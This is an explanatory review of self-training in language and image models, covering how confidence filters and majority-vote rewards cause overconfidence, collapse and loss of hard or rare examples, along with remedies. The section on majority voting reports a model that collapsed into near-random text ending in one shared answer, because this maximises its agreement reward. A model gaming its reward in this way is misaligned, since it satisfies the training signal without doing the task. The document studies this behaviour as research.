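If a confidence filter accepts a confident wrong answer, training on that answer makes the model more confident in it, so the filter is more likely to accept it again. This is called *confirmation bias*. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studied it in an image classifier that learned from 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and from its own predictions on the rest. The classifier fitted its own wrong predictions and ended with an error rate of 11.4 per cent. Blending pairs of pictures and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence, cut the error rate to 7.2 per cent.

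### Why a 95 per cent threshold stops meaning 95 per cent

A model is *calibrated* if 80 per cent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. The precision of a set of accepted answers then equals their average confidence. If a filter accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, at most about 5 per cent of the accepted answers will be wrong, as long as the questions resemble those on which the model is calibrated.

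This holds in the first round, but training on the accepted answers changes the scores. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, each with two plausible answers. Its confidence in its preferred answer is 0.97 on 400 questions, 0.85 on 300 and 0.60 on 300, so 12, 45 and 120 of these answers are wrong. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example of a moving scorer, each round squares and rescales the model's probabilities on all the questions.

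| Model supplying the scores | Confidence in the three groups | Answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| first model | 0.97, 0.85, 0.60 | 400 | 3% |
| after 1 round | 0.999, 0.97, 0.69 | 700 | 8% |
| after 2 rounds | over 0.999, 0.999, 0.84 | 700 | 8% |
| after 3 rounds | over 0.999, over 0.999, 0.96 | 1,000 | 18% |

After three rounds every answer passes the threshold, although 18 per cent are wrong. The model's preferred answers and the order of the three groups have not changed. It has kept its *discrimination*, the tendency of right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and has lost only its calibration. Dividing all its log-odds by 8 would restore the original scores.

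The 12 errors in the most confident group are harder to undo. The right answers to those questions start with a probability of 0.03, which falls to about one in a trillion after three rounds. Even filtering with a perfect answer key wouldn't recover them then, because the model would almost never write them.

### What five rounds did to a model's confidence

Sumit and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination separately in a real training loop. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions, then fine-tuned it on all its answers. They repeated this for five rounds, starting each round from the latest model. The basic loop has no filter, so it shows what happens to the scores a confidence filter would use. They ran the loop three times with different random seeds and tested the models on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

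The first model was right 57.3 per cent of the time, but its average confidence was 96.3 per cent. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated it before the loop began, by dividing its log-probabilities by a constant called the temperature. They applied the same constant to the final model and defined *calibration drift* as its average confidence minus its accuracy. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

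Over the five rounds, accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704. Calibration drift reached +0.049, so the model had become overconfident by about 5 percentage points. On the 120 questions where the model was most confident, a fifth of the total, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent, and the number of errors rose from 16 to 24. A filter that kept only these answers would have let through 50 per cent more errors, and someone tracking only overall accuracy would have seen almost no sign of the increase.

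Self-training does not always have this effect. Training a model on exact samples of its own output leaves it unchanged on average, by the zero-gradient argument given earlier. If a question has two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the likely answer is sampled nine times as often, but each sample of the unlikely one shifts the model nine times as much in the opposite direction. Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two common practices that upset this balance.

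- **Truncated sampling.** The loop used top-p sampling at 0.95, which picks each next word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. If one word reaches 0.95 alone, the sampler always picks it, and the unlikely words never get to pull back. This happened at 73 per cent of steps in the first model and 90 per cent after five rounds, so truncation becomes more severe as the model sharpens.
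- **Fitting each answer twice.** The loop went through the training set two times. With only one sampled answer per question, the second pass pulls the model further towards that answer instead of towards its full range of answers.

The standard loop kept 79.5 per cent of the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, each round. Turning off truncation alone raised this to 85.6 per cent, and fitting each answer only once raised it to 94.4 per cent. A control run that trained twice on half of the answers, for the same number of steps as the single pass, kept 88.1 per cent, so less training explains only part of the improvement. With both changes the entropy stayed flat, as the zero-gradient argument predicts, though Sumit and colleagues ran this version with only one seed. That model still ended up underconfident on the multiple-choice questions, with a drift of −0.073, so steady entropy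 doesn't guarantee calibration.

Sumit and colleagues then added a confidence filter that kept the more confident half of each round's answers. The final drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half with the same amount of training. This direction is expected, because the filter selects the answers the model is least uncertain about. The test used one seed and one selection rule, and they present it as a warning. The gap is about twice the standard deviation between the random-half runs (0.021), so chance is a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

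### Majority vote as the training signal

A developer can also score an answer by how many of the model's other attempts agree with it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, based the reward in reinforcement learning on this agreement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 solutions to each maths problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was the most common one, and 0 otherwise. The most common answer was always taken from the newest version of the model's solutions, so the scoring changed as the model trained.

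The early gains were about as large as those from training on the correct answers. The model's average accuracy on three held-out competition sets peaked at about double the original model's. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving the model. The model collapsed similarly after more than two passes through an easier set of 12,000 problems. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because all 32 answers to a problem agree.

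*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards that a model can compute for itself, though the failures differed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. Even with the most stable settings tested, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

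Their theorem describes what majority voting does to one problem. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimizes the reward in each round, then

```
p / (1 − p)   →   e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)
```

This is the selection recursion with a/b replaced by e^(1/β), except that the favoured answer is the most common one, whether or not it is right. Ordinary training steps move the model in the same direction, but less far. If the majority answer never changes, its probability approaches 1. When He et al. trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward, its answer switched between right and wrong on only 3. On the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in the answer it already favoured.

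More votes can't correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors caused by too few votes from errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong. If a model gives the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time and the right one 40 per cent, the wrong answer wins about 65 per cent of votes among 3 samples and 98 per cent of votes among 101. Collecting more training examples doesn't remove the second kind of error either. Wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

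*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that weak majorities can be especially influential under GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so each answer in a majority with vote share f gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), which is 1.7 for a majority of 25 per cent and 0.33 for one of 90 per cent. The paper proposes rewarding an answer only if the votes are concentrated on one answer and well separated from the rest.

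Training on a correct majority answer can also reinforce bad reasoning. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, give the example of a model that correctly picks 0°C as the temperature of ice, but only because it mistakes the other options, including 32°C, for boiling points. Training on this solution could teach it that water boils at 32°C. They added the model's confidence in the reasoning to the score. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 35.5 per cent accuracy on a graduate-level science test, against 33.7 per cent for a method that used votes alone, but accuracy on the hardest maths problems was slightly lower.

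### Why wrong majorities do little harm at first

Training on majority-vote answers produces gains on new problems close to those from training on correct answers, which would be hard to explain if voting only reinforced each problem's existing answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this early success by looking at whole batches. All problems share the same parameters, and with batches of at least 64 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on it. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

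If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows with the square root of the batch size, while the useful signal grows in proportion to the batch size. Quadrupling a large batch then halves the relative error. If the wrong labels push the model in a common direction, part of the error remains no matter how large the batch is.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways and scoring how closely the direction of the expected update matched that from clean labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels at random left the score at 1, within error. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length lowered it to 0.29, and flipping 31 per cent that way lowered it to −0.13, so training would have made the model worse. Majority voting scored 1.00 because its mistakes were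 specific to individual problems.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on majority labels and, separately, on correct ones. On 500 maths problems, the accuracy of a single answer rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority labels and 26.2 with correct ones. The accuracy of a 64-way vote rose from 74.7 to only 77.2 per cent with majority labels, but to 84.5 per cent with correct ones. Most of the gain from majority labels was therefore sharpening. However, 13 of 66 hard held-out problems with a wrong majority acquired a correct one, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

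These runs are far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall. The errors of successive steps also had a small component in common, so their sum grew slightly faster than a sum of unrelated errors would. The cancellation can therefore explain the early gains, but a later collapse is still possible.

### How errors spread across problems

Reinforcing each problem's own majority answer would make accuracy level off, so it doesn't explain why the model collapses to giving the same answer to every problem. The collapse also depends on the number of problems. In 600 steps of majority-vote training, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it with 512 or more.

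Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model of N problems, each with two possible answers. Let p_i be the probability of the first answer to problem i and z_i its log-odds. One part of z_i is specific to the problem, and another is a parameter shared by all problems, such as a general preference for one answer. The strength of the sharing is λ. With three votes per problem and learning rate η, the average change is

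```
dz_i/dt  =  (η/N) · F_i   +   η·λ² · (average of F over all problems)

F_i  =  p_i · (1 − p_i) · (2p_i − 1)
```

The first term strengthens each problem's own majority, and it weakens as N grows because the developer trains on each problem less often. The second term moves all problems towards the same answer. It is zero if the model favours each answer on half the problems, but random noise soon creates an imbalance. The imbalance then grows as long as most problems are undecided, meaning that p_i is between 0.21 and 0.79. A larger training set keeps them undecided for longer, which gives the imbalance more time to grow.

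The number of problems at which collapse sets in is roughly proportional to 1/λ², and it is higher for models that start out more confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62 per cent, it was about 536. Ding chose λ instead of measuring it in a language model, so the similarity to He and colleagues' figure of 512 is not evidence for the theory.

A small transformer that compared sums of digits provides better evidence. It never collapsed when Ding built it without the shared direction, but it did once Ding added that direction back. The theory was less accurate on individual cases. It predicted 71 per cent of them correctly, and the network collapsed more often than predicted. Ding also tried rewarding the network for keeping its overall mix of answers balanced. This prevented the collapse to one answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because another pattern unrelated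 to the task took over.

An error can become permanent on one problem without spreading to others. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, but accuracy had improved on two separate sets of competition problems.

### Two opposite ways to prevent collapse

A confidence filter trains the model on outputs to which it already gives high probability. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse with a loss function called truncated cross-entropy, which ignores every token (a word or part of a word) to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. The example stays in the training set, but those tokens don't affect the update.

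For a bell curve, keeping only samples within two standard deviations of the newest model's mean multiplies the variance by 0.77 each round, so it falls to 8 per cent of its starting value in ten rounds. Dropping the most probable samples instead, those within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean (about 8 per cent of all samples), raises the variance by about 9 per cent. This can offset a sampler that favours likely outputs, but only if it removes the right share of samples. In a simulation by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, dropping too many made the variance grow out of control.

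Both methods can be said to prevent collapse because the claims concern different training loops and different measures. Fu and colleagues' theorem bounds the model's error under filtering with a frozen scorer, even when all the training data are synthetic. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues added new human-written text at each of six stages and had the newest model rewrite everything from earlier stages. They defined failure as a score below 75 per cent on a test of whether the model rates true continuations of its training text above false ones. By this measure, truncated cross-entropy delayed failure by a factor of 2.3, though their conclusion gives the factor as over 1.7.

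The final differences were modest. On Wikipedia text, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.4 per cent on this test with the new loss and 69.2 with the usual one. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues measured whether the model's confidence still predicted correctness. Sumit and colleagues tried both approaches in only one loop, and accuracy hardly changed with either. Keeping the most confident half left the model overconfident, with a drift of +0.046, while truncated cross-entropy left it close to calibrated, at −0.019.

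### Which remedies help?

The results below are averages over three seeds from the five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues. The focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. In the last row, correct answers from the original data sets replaced half of the model's own answers.

| Training loop | Calibration drift | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
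|---|---|---|---|
| first model | – | 0.711 | 86.7% |
| standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| each answer fitted once | −0.017 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| half correct answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 88.1% |

Fitting each answer once takes the least compute of these changes, since it halves the training. It kept the model close to calibrated and prevented most of the loss among the most confident answers. Focal loss and using two samples improved the ranking of answers but left the model underconfident. A fixed threshold would then reject many good answers, though recalibration could correct this.

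Recalibrating in each round keeps the meaning of the threshold stable. Sumit and colleagues did this without new labels, by choosing the temperature that made the model's average uncertainty match that of the calibrated first model. This worked nearly as well as recalibrating on labelled questions in all but one of their variants. In the standard loop, though, recalibration made no measurable difference after five rounds; the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.090 with or without it. It helped when the drift was large, cutting the gap from 0.192 to 0.074 in the loop with half correct answers.

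Changing the temperature generally can't improve the ranking, so wrong answers that the model rates above right ones mostly stay above them. The label-free method also assumes that the model should remain as uncertain as it was at the start, which would make the model underconfident if it had become much more accurate.

A frozen scorer stops the votes from reinforcing themselves. When Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority labels from the original model, training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy. But old labels may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues compared labels from the original model with labels from the newest model after 20 training steps. The labels were almost equally accurate, with 33 per cent of majorities correct for the original model and 35 per cent for the newest, but the old labels provided only 63 per cent of the useful part of the update, while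 the new ones provided 98 per cent. The original model's wrong majorities also stay in the training set for as long as the developer uses its labels.

Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the third of DAPO problems where the model's sampled answers agreed most. They could choose these problems without labels. This greatly delayed the collapse, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data. The filter has this effect because it leaves out the problems on which the model has the most to learn.

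A few labelled examples can show when to stop training. Holding out 1 per cent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a stopping point close to peak performance on every test set. Stopping there prevents the collapse, but correcting the errors the model has already learned requires training on labelled data. Arazo and colleagues point out that with 500 labelled pictures and batches of 100, an average batch contains only one picture with a reliable label. They set a minimum number of labelled pictures per batch so that correct labels kept counteracting the model's mistakes throughout training.

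## What happens to inputs and answers the filter rarely accepts?

A filter changes the mix of examples that the next model trains on, even when nearly everything it accepts is correct, and precision doesn't measure this change. Hard inputs become scarce because the model rarely answers them correctly. Rare correct answers to an input can also become scarcer if the filter accepts them less often than common ones.

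### Hard inputs in the accepted set

Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are easy and the model answers 90 per cent of them correctly. The other 10 per cent are hard, and it gets only 5 per cent of those right. The filter accepts correct answers with probability a = 0.9 and wrong ones with probability b = 0.1. For 1,000 attempts, the expected numbers are:

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
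|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct and accepted | 729 | 4.5 | 733.5 |
| Wrong and accepted | 9 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| Precision | 98.8% | 32% | 97.5% |
| Share of the accepted set | 98.1% | 1.9% | 100% |

The accepted set is 97.5 per cent correct overall, but two-thirds of the accepted answers to hard inputs are wrong. Hard inputs account for more than half of the accepted mistakes, although their share of the set has fallen from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

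With a better filter, answers to hard inputs make up an even smaller share of the accepted answers. A perfect filter would accept 815 answers, and only 5 of them (0.6 per cent) would be to hard inputs.

The scarcity of hard examples wouldn't matter if training fitted every input separately and exactly. Accuracy on the hard inputs would then follow the selection recursion, rising from 5 per cent to 32 per cent after one round and 81 per cent after two, however few examples those inputs supplied. Real training falls short partly because samples are finite. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 66 per cent chance that none is correct. All inputs also share the same parameters, so 738 easy examples affect the model far more than 14 hard ones.

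If the model writes the problems as well as the answers, hard problems become rarer even with exact fitting. They fall from 10 per cent of the problems it writes to 1.9 per cent, then 0.8, and eventually 0.6. By then the model solves nearly all of the few hard problems it still writes.

### Tail narrowing in language models

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this imbalance in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of maths solutions written by GPT-3.5 and filtered by final answer. Part of MetaMathQA is based on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 is the largest group in MATH, but 51.1 per cent of level 5 problems had no new solution in this part of MetaMathQA, and solutions to the rest made up only 10.5 per cent of it. The main cause was giving every problem the same number of attempts. The bias was much weaker on school maths, where most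 problems are easy enough for a few attempts to succeed.

In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on their own correct solutions over several rounds. In each round, the current model made k attempts at every problem, and they trained the original base model on the correct ones. When k was one or two, three of the models ended up worse than after training on the human-written solutions alone. With larger k, most of the gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. The accepted solutions were shorter and more predictable than the human-written data, and more often about easy problems.

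Ding and colleagues then added a human-written solution for each problem the model had failed to solve, which improved results at every k they tried. This is good evidence that the absence of hard problems from the training data causes part of the plateau, although the added solutions also contain human reasoning that the model had not produced.

A loop can also lose variety without a filter. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) measured the overlap between a model's outputs with a score called Self-BLEU, which rose from 0.32 to 0.64 in a loop without verification. Showing that a filter caused a drop in variety therefore requires a comparison with an unfiltered loop.

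### Rare correct answers

Suppose a single problem has two correct methods, and the filter accepts the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, perhaps because the answer-checking program sometimes misreads the second method's notation. These are the acceptance rates from the cat-and-dog example, so after ten rounds the ratio of the second method to the first is 0.31 times its starting value. If the second method started at 5 per cent of the correct solutions, its share would fall to 1.6 per cent.

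A filter that treats two methods alike can still lose the rarer one. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning has two biases that favor more probable answers. The first, selection bias, is that training is more likely to raise the probability of a correct answer if that answer was more probable under the original model. The second, reinforcement bias, is that when training has access to every correct answer, each gains in proportion to its original probability.

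The selection bias from limited sampling is a greater danger to rare correct answers than the filter itself. Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities 0.3 and 0.03, and the rest of the model's answers are wrong. If the filter is perfect and the next model fits the accepted answers exactly, these probabilities rise to 0.91 and 0.09, and their ratio stays at 10 to 1. But with only eight attempts, the common solution appears at least once 94 per cent of the time and the rare one only 22 per cent. In the other 78 per cent of cases, the next model's training data contains no example of the rare solution.

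*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) predicts different kinds of loss for different training methods when the only signal is a single score such as correctness. Under STaR, one strategy wins and the others disappear. Under GRPO, the shares of the correct strategies drift at random. The STaR result may seem surprising, because the selection recursion keeps equally acceptable answers in their original proportions. But the recursion assumes exact fitting, and small training steps behave differently. Suppose that each answer has its own adjustable score, that the filter is perfect and that c is the total probability of correct answers. One average step with learning rate η then changes the balance between two correct answers by

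```
change in log(p_1/p_2)  =  η · (1 − c) · (p_1 − p_2)
```

If p_1 is larger, the ratio grows as long as the model still makes mistakes, because training samples the more common answer more often and so raises its score more. This would also explain why the most common correct approach wins in Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO. That result conflicts with the prediction of random drift. Rare approaches can disappear in either case, but under random drift a common one sometimes disappears instead.

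### A verifier that knows only part of the data

A verifier may accept some correct examples less often because it has little data like them. For example, a hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own real ones will tend to reject realistic records of the kinds of patient it rarely treats. Qiao and colleagues show that this sort of filter removes the stability that accumulating data normally provides.

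Qiao and colleagues prove two theorems about a training loop in which the data follow a bell curve in one or more dimensions. Each round, the current model generates samples, and the filter keeps a fixed share α with the highest scores. The score peaks at a target u*, which represents the centre of the verifier's own data. The developer adds the kept samples to all the earlier data and refits the mean and covariance.

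- The mean converges to u* and the covariance to zero, with probability one. The model ends up producing copies of a single point.
- The total variance after t rounds is at most of order t^(−ψ), for some constant ψ above zero. This is a power law, so the variance falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

In one dimension, the exponent comes from a short calculation. Let q be the average squared distance of a kept sample from the current mean, measured in units of the current variance. Without selection q is 1. At round t, the new batch makes up a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the pool, so

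```
new variance  ≈  old variance × ( 1 − (1 − q)/(t + 1) )
```

The product of these factors over many rounds is proportional to t^(−(1−q)), so ψ is 1 − q. The table applies this to a filter that keeps the samples nearest to the mean, assuming the mean is already at the target and the samples are very large.

| Share of samples kept | ψ | Variance left after 10 rounds, old data kept | After 100 rounds, old data kept | After 10 rounds, old data discarded |
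|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.24 | 60% | 36% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.86 | 14% | 2% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | nearly 1 | 9% | 1% | under 0.001% |

Accumulation greatly slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Even a filter that rejects one sample in twenty removes most of the variance within 100 rounds.

Both theorems assume that the score is concave near u* (it curves downwards in every direction) and that the model starts within the *local basin*, the region around u* where selection moves the model towards u*. The power law also requires the model to stay there. This matters because q can exceed 1. If the target were two standard deviations from the mean and the filter kept only samples very close to the target, q would be about 4, and the pool's variance would grow at first. The theorems therefore apply to a verifier whose reference differs from the model's mean but is not far from it.

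A developer who monitored only the distance from the original distribution could miss this collapse. Qiao and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It levels off at a finite value even though all variety has gone.

In simulations with ten dimensions and α = 0.05, the variance fell at nearly the same rate with 100, 300 or 500 samples per round. Sample size made little difference because the filter's preference causes the loss, and it affects large samples as much as small ones. Generating more data does slow collapse in an unfiltered loop where each round's data replaces the last.

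Qiao and colleagues also ran 200 rounds on distributions their theorems don't cover. With accumulation and no filter, the spread stayed between 95 and 104 per cent of its starting value. With the filter, it fell below 15 per cent in every case, and below 2 per cent for the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. The average deviation for the Laplace distribution dropped from about 2.0 to 0.24.

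The simulations also included a mixture with a smaller cluster separate from the main one. With 500 samples per round, the filter lowered the smallest component's share from 24 to 16 per cent when data accumulated, and from 21 to 1 per cent when new data replaced old. With 100 samples per round and replacement, resampling alone eliminated the component, even without a filter. These simulations support the mechanism outside the bell-curve case, but they don't show that the same power law holds there.

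### Pooling several partial references

For their image experiments, Qiao and colleagues divided real images very unevenly among ten parties, which represented institutions that can't share raw data. In each round, an image generator produced 200,000 images and a selection method kept 50,000. The table gives FID (lower is better) after ten rounds.

| How the images were selected | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Faces (CelebA) |
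|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| nearest to the centre of the local real images | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| best match to the covariance of the local real images | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| one shared average reference | 85 | 69 | 75 |
| scores from all ten parties | 71 | 65 | 69 |

On the two sets of varied objects, selecting images by comparing them with a local reference worked worse than choosing at random. It helped on faces, probably because all faces have similar structures. It also helped when each party's images were a representative sample, so the harm came from dividing the images unevenly among the parties, not from selection itself.

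The last two rows show Qiao and colleagues' proposed remedies. In one, the parties jointly compute an average of their distributions without exchanging raw images, and the developer selects images that bring the synthetic data closer to that average. In the other, every party scores every image, and the selection rule gives less credit for each further image that suits the same party. The second method preserves differences between the parties that averaging can blur, but the parties must repeat its main computation whenever the synthetic images change. Neither method can protect a kind of image that no party holds. Qiao and colleagues also warn that a biased majority could distort the shared reference.

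In one test, a language model, Llama-2-7B, was trained repeatedly on its own news summaries. The filter compared the summaries only with articles about technology. On other topics, the resulting model did worse than one trained on randomly chosen summaries, and most of the damage occurred in the early rounds. A filter built from one department's documents could plausibly make a company's model worse on other departments' topics.

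### When a count hides the loss

Counting the members of a rare group may not be enough to show that it is disappearing. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on pictures of T-shirts and bags. Bags, the rare group, made up 20 per cent of the real data. Each training set had 72 new real pictures and 56 from the previous model. The researchers did not filter the generated pictures, but they added random noise to the compressed codes from which the generator produces them.

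The broad region contained every picture that a fixed classifier labelled as a bag. The core contained only typical bags, which the classifier rated at least as bag-like as the median real bag. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the core's share of the pictures had fallen to 57.4 per cent of its share in the real data. Without the added noise, it fell to 81.9 per cent.

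The count stayed up because T-shirts distorted by the noise made up for the lost bags. On average, each round of noise raised the share of the 56 synthetic pictures in the broad region by 2.3 percentage points, as distorted T-shirts crossed the boundary. It lowered the share in the core by 3.7 points, as typical bags became less typical. This happened even though more than half of every training set was new real data.

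The experiment provides no evidence about what filters do, but the limits of a simple count also matter in filtered loops. A filter that accepts typical examples more often would have the opposite effect on a rare group, keeping its typical members and removing its unusual ones. A simple count could miss that too, so a developer needs to track both the typical and the unusual members of each group.

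Zhang and colleagues also found a way to estimate the risk with less computation. They measured how a model responds to different training sets in single rounds, and used this to predict how often the core would shrink below half its proper size after six rounds. On simple two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of generator. It was 16.4 points for the tenth, whose outputs kept drifting from round to round in a way that single-round measurements didn't capture.

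### Giving hard inputs more attempts

The simplest remedy for scarce hard inputs is a quota, where the developer keeps sampling each problem until it has, say, 40 accepted solutions. With a perfect filter, a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time needs about 44 attempts, and one it solves 5 per cent of the time needs about 800.

Tong and colleagues compared two such schemes with the usual method of making the same number of attempts at every problem. One scheme collected 40 correct solutions per problem. The other collected more for harder problems, in proportion to how often the model failed, with up to 192 for the hardest and at least one for every problem. Each training set had about 590,000 examples, all generated by the same 7-billion-parameter maths model. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on six maths tests.

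| Model trained on the solutions | Equal attempts | Equal numbers of correct solutions | More solutions for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points, and the two stronger ones about 1 point or less. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, so new problems would help them more than new solutions. The models trained only once, on data from a separate generator, so the results don't show whether quotas keep a loop balanced over many rounds.

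When Tong and colleagues added a single correct solution for each problem that equal sampling had missed, accuracy on the competition problems hardly changed, so one solution per hard problem was not enough. Easy problems often needed only one, and when the training set was small, ensuring that every problem had one raised school-maths accuracy by about 8 points.

Hard problems take up most of the computing. Filling the equal quota for 90 per cent of the problems took about 5 million attempts, and the scheme that favoured hard problems took more than 15 million. Tong and colleagues went on to fill over 95 per cent of the quotas, which took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. They think stopping at 85 or 90 per cent might have worked nearly as well.

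A quota also raises the share of wrong examples when the filter is imperfect. In the opening example, restoring hard inputs to 10 per cent of the accepted set lowers overall precision from 97.5 to 92 per cent, because two-thirds of the accepted answers to hard inputs are wrong. If hard inputs made up half the set, precision would be 65 per cent. A developer who adds quotas therefore needs a stricter filter for hard inputs than for easy ones.

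Ding and colleagues tried to reduce the number of attempts by giving the model hints. They compared plain resampling with several kinds of help on problems that the model solved less than half the time. The table gives results for two of their models. Accuracy is averaged over the three data sets that supplied the training problems.

| Method | Llama2-7B: attempts | Problems solved | Accuracy | Llama3-8B: attempts | Problems solved | Accuracy |
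|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts per problem | 0.24 million | 52.6% | 21.5% | 0.24 million | 68.6% | 36.9% |
| up to 64 more on hard problems | 1.11 million | 77.1% | 23.7% | 0.85 million | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| up to 128 more on hard problems | 1.67 million | 80.7% | 23.8% | 1.26 million | 88.7% | 37.6% |
| full solution as a hint | 0.34 million | 99.9% | 24.3% | 0.29 million | 99.8% | 39.1% |
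| first steps of a solution as a hint | 0.38 million | 82.0% | 25.9% | 0.32 million | 90.2% | 41.6% |

Increasing the extra attempts from 64 to 128 solved a few more problems, with little or no gain in accuracy. The partial hints worked best on both models and used about a quarter as many attempts as the 128-attempt method.

With the full solution as a hint, the model solved nearly every problem but learned less than it did from partial hints, so input coverage alone doesn't explain these results. Ding and colleagues found that the model tended to skip steps when it could see the whole solution, so more of the accepted solutions may have contained too little reasoning to learn from.

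### Sampling and training for varied answers

More attempts bring little benefit if they all fail in the same way. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) made the attempts differ by injecting random embeddings, numerical vectors like those that represent words inside a model. This produced at least one correct solution for 49.7 per cent of the problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rarely solved, against 23.8 per cent for ordinary sampling with the same number of attempts. Although this roughly doubled the number of hard problems covered, the model's accuracy after training on the correct solutions was only 1.66 points higher than that of a model trained on the ordinary samples.

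Variety can matter more than the number of correct answers. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) generated answers that followed different strategies in competitive programming and in planning stories. Training on these answers gave better results under repeated sampling than training on independent samples, even when independent sampling had a larger budget and found more correct answers. Training on the varied answers also gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point.

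In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) trained a model to vary its answers without filtering them. Qwen3-4B wrote five solutions to each programming problem, one after another. Each prompt included any earlier attempts and an instruction to write a different solution. The researchers then trained the model to produce each solution from the problem alone.

Pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of 100 sampled answers is correct, rose by 10.8, 12.5 and 12.4 percentage points on three sets of problems. Training on five independent solutions instead changed it by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points, so the gain came from the variety of the solutions. Single-attempt accuracy fell by about 2 points on two of the sets and 6 points on the third. Filtering out wrong solutions before training made relatively little difference.

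Raising the original model's sampling temperature had part of the same effect. On one of the three sets, the best temperature raised its pass@100 from 85 to 91 per cent, while the retrained model reached 96 per cent. The original model's programs were still less varied in structure than the retrained model's. Fithian and colleagues ran only one cycle, and they note that their experiments don't show what would happen if the model trained repeatedly on its own varied answers.

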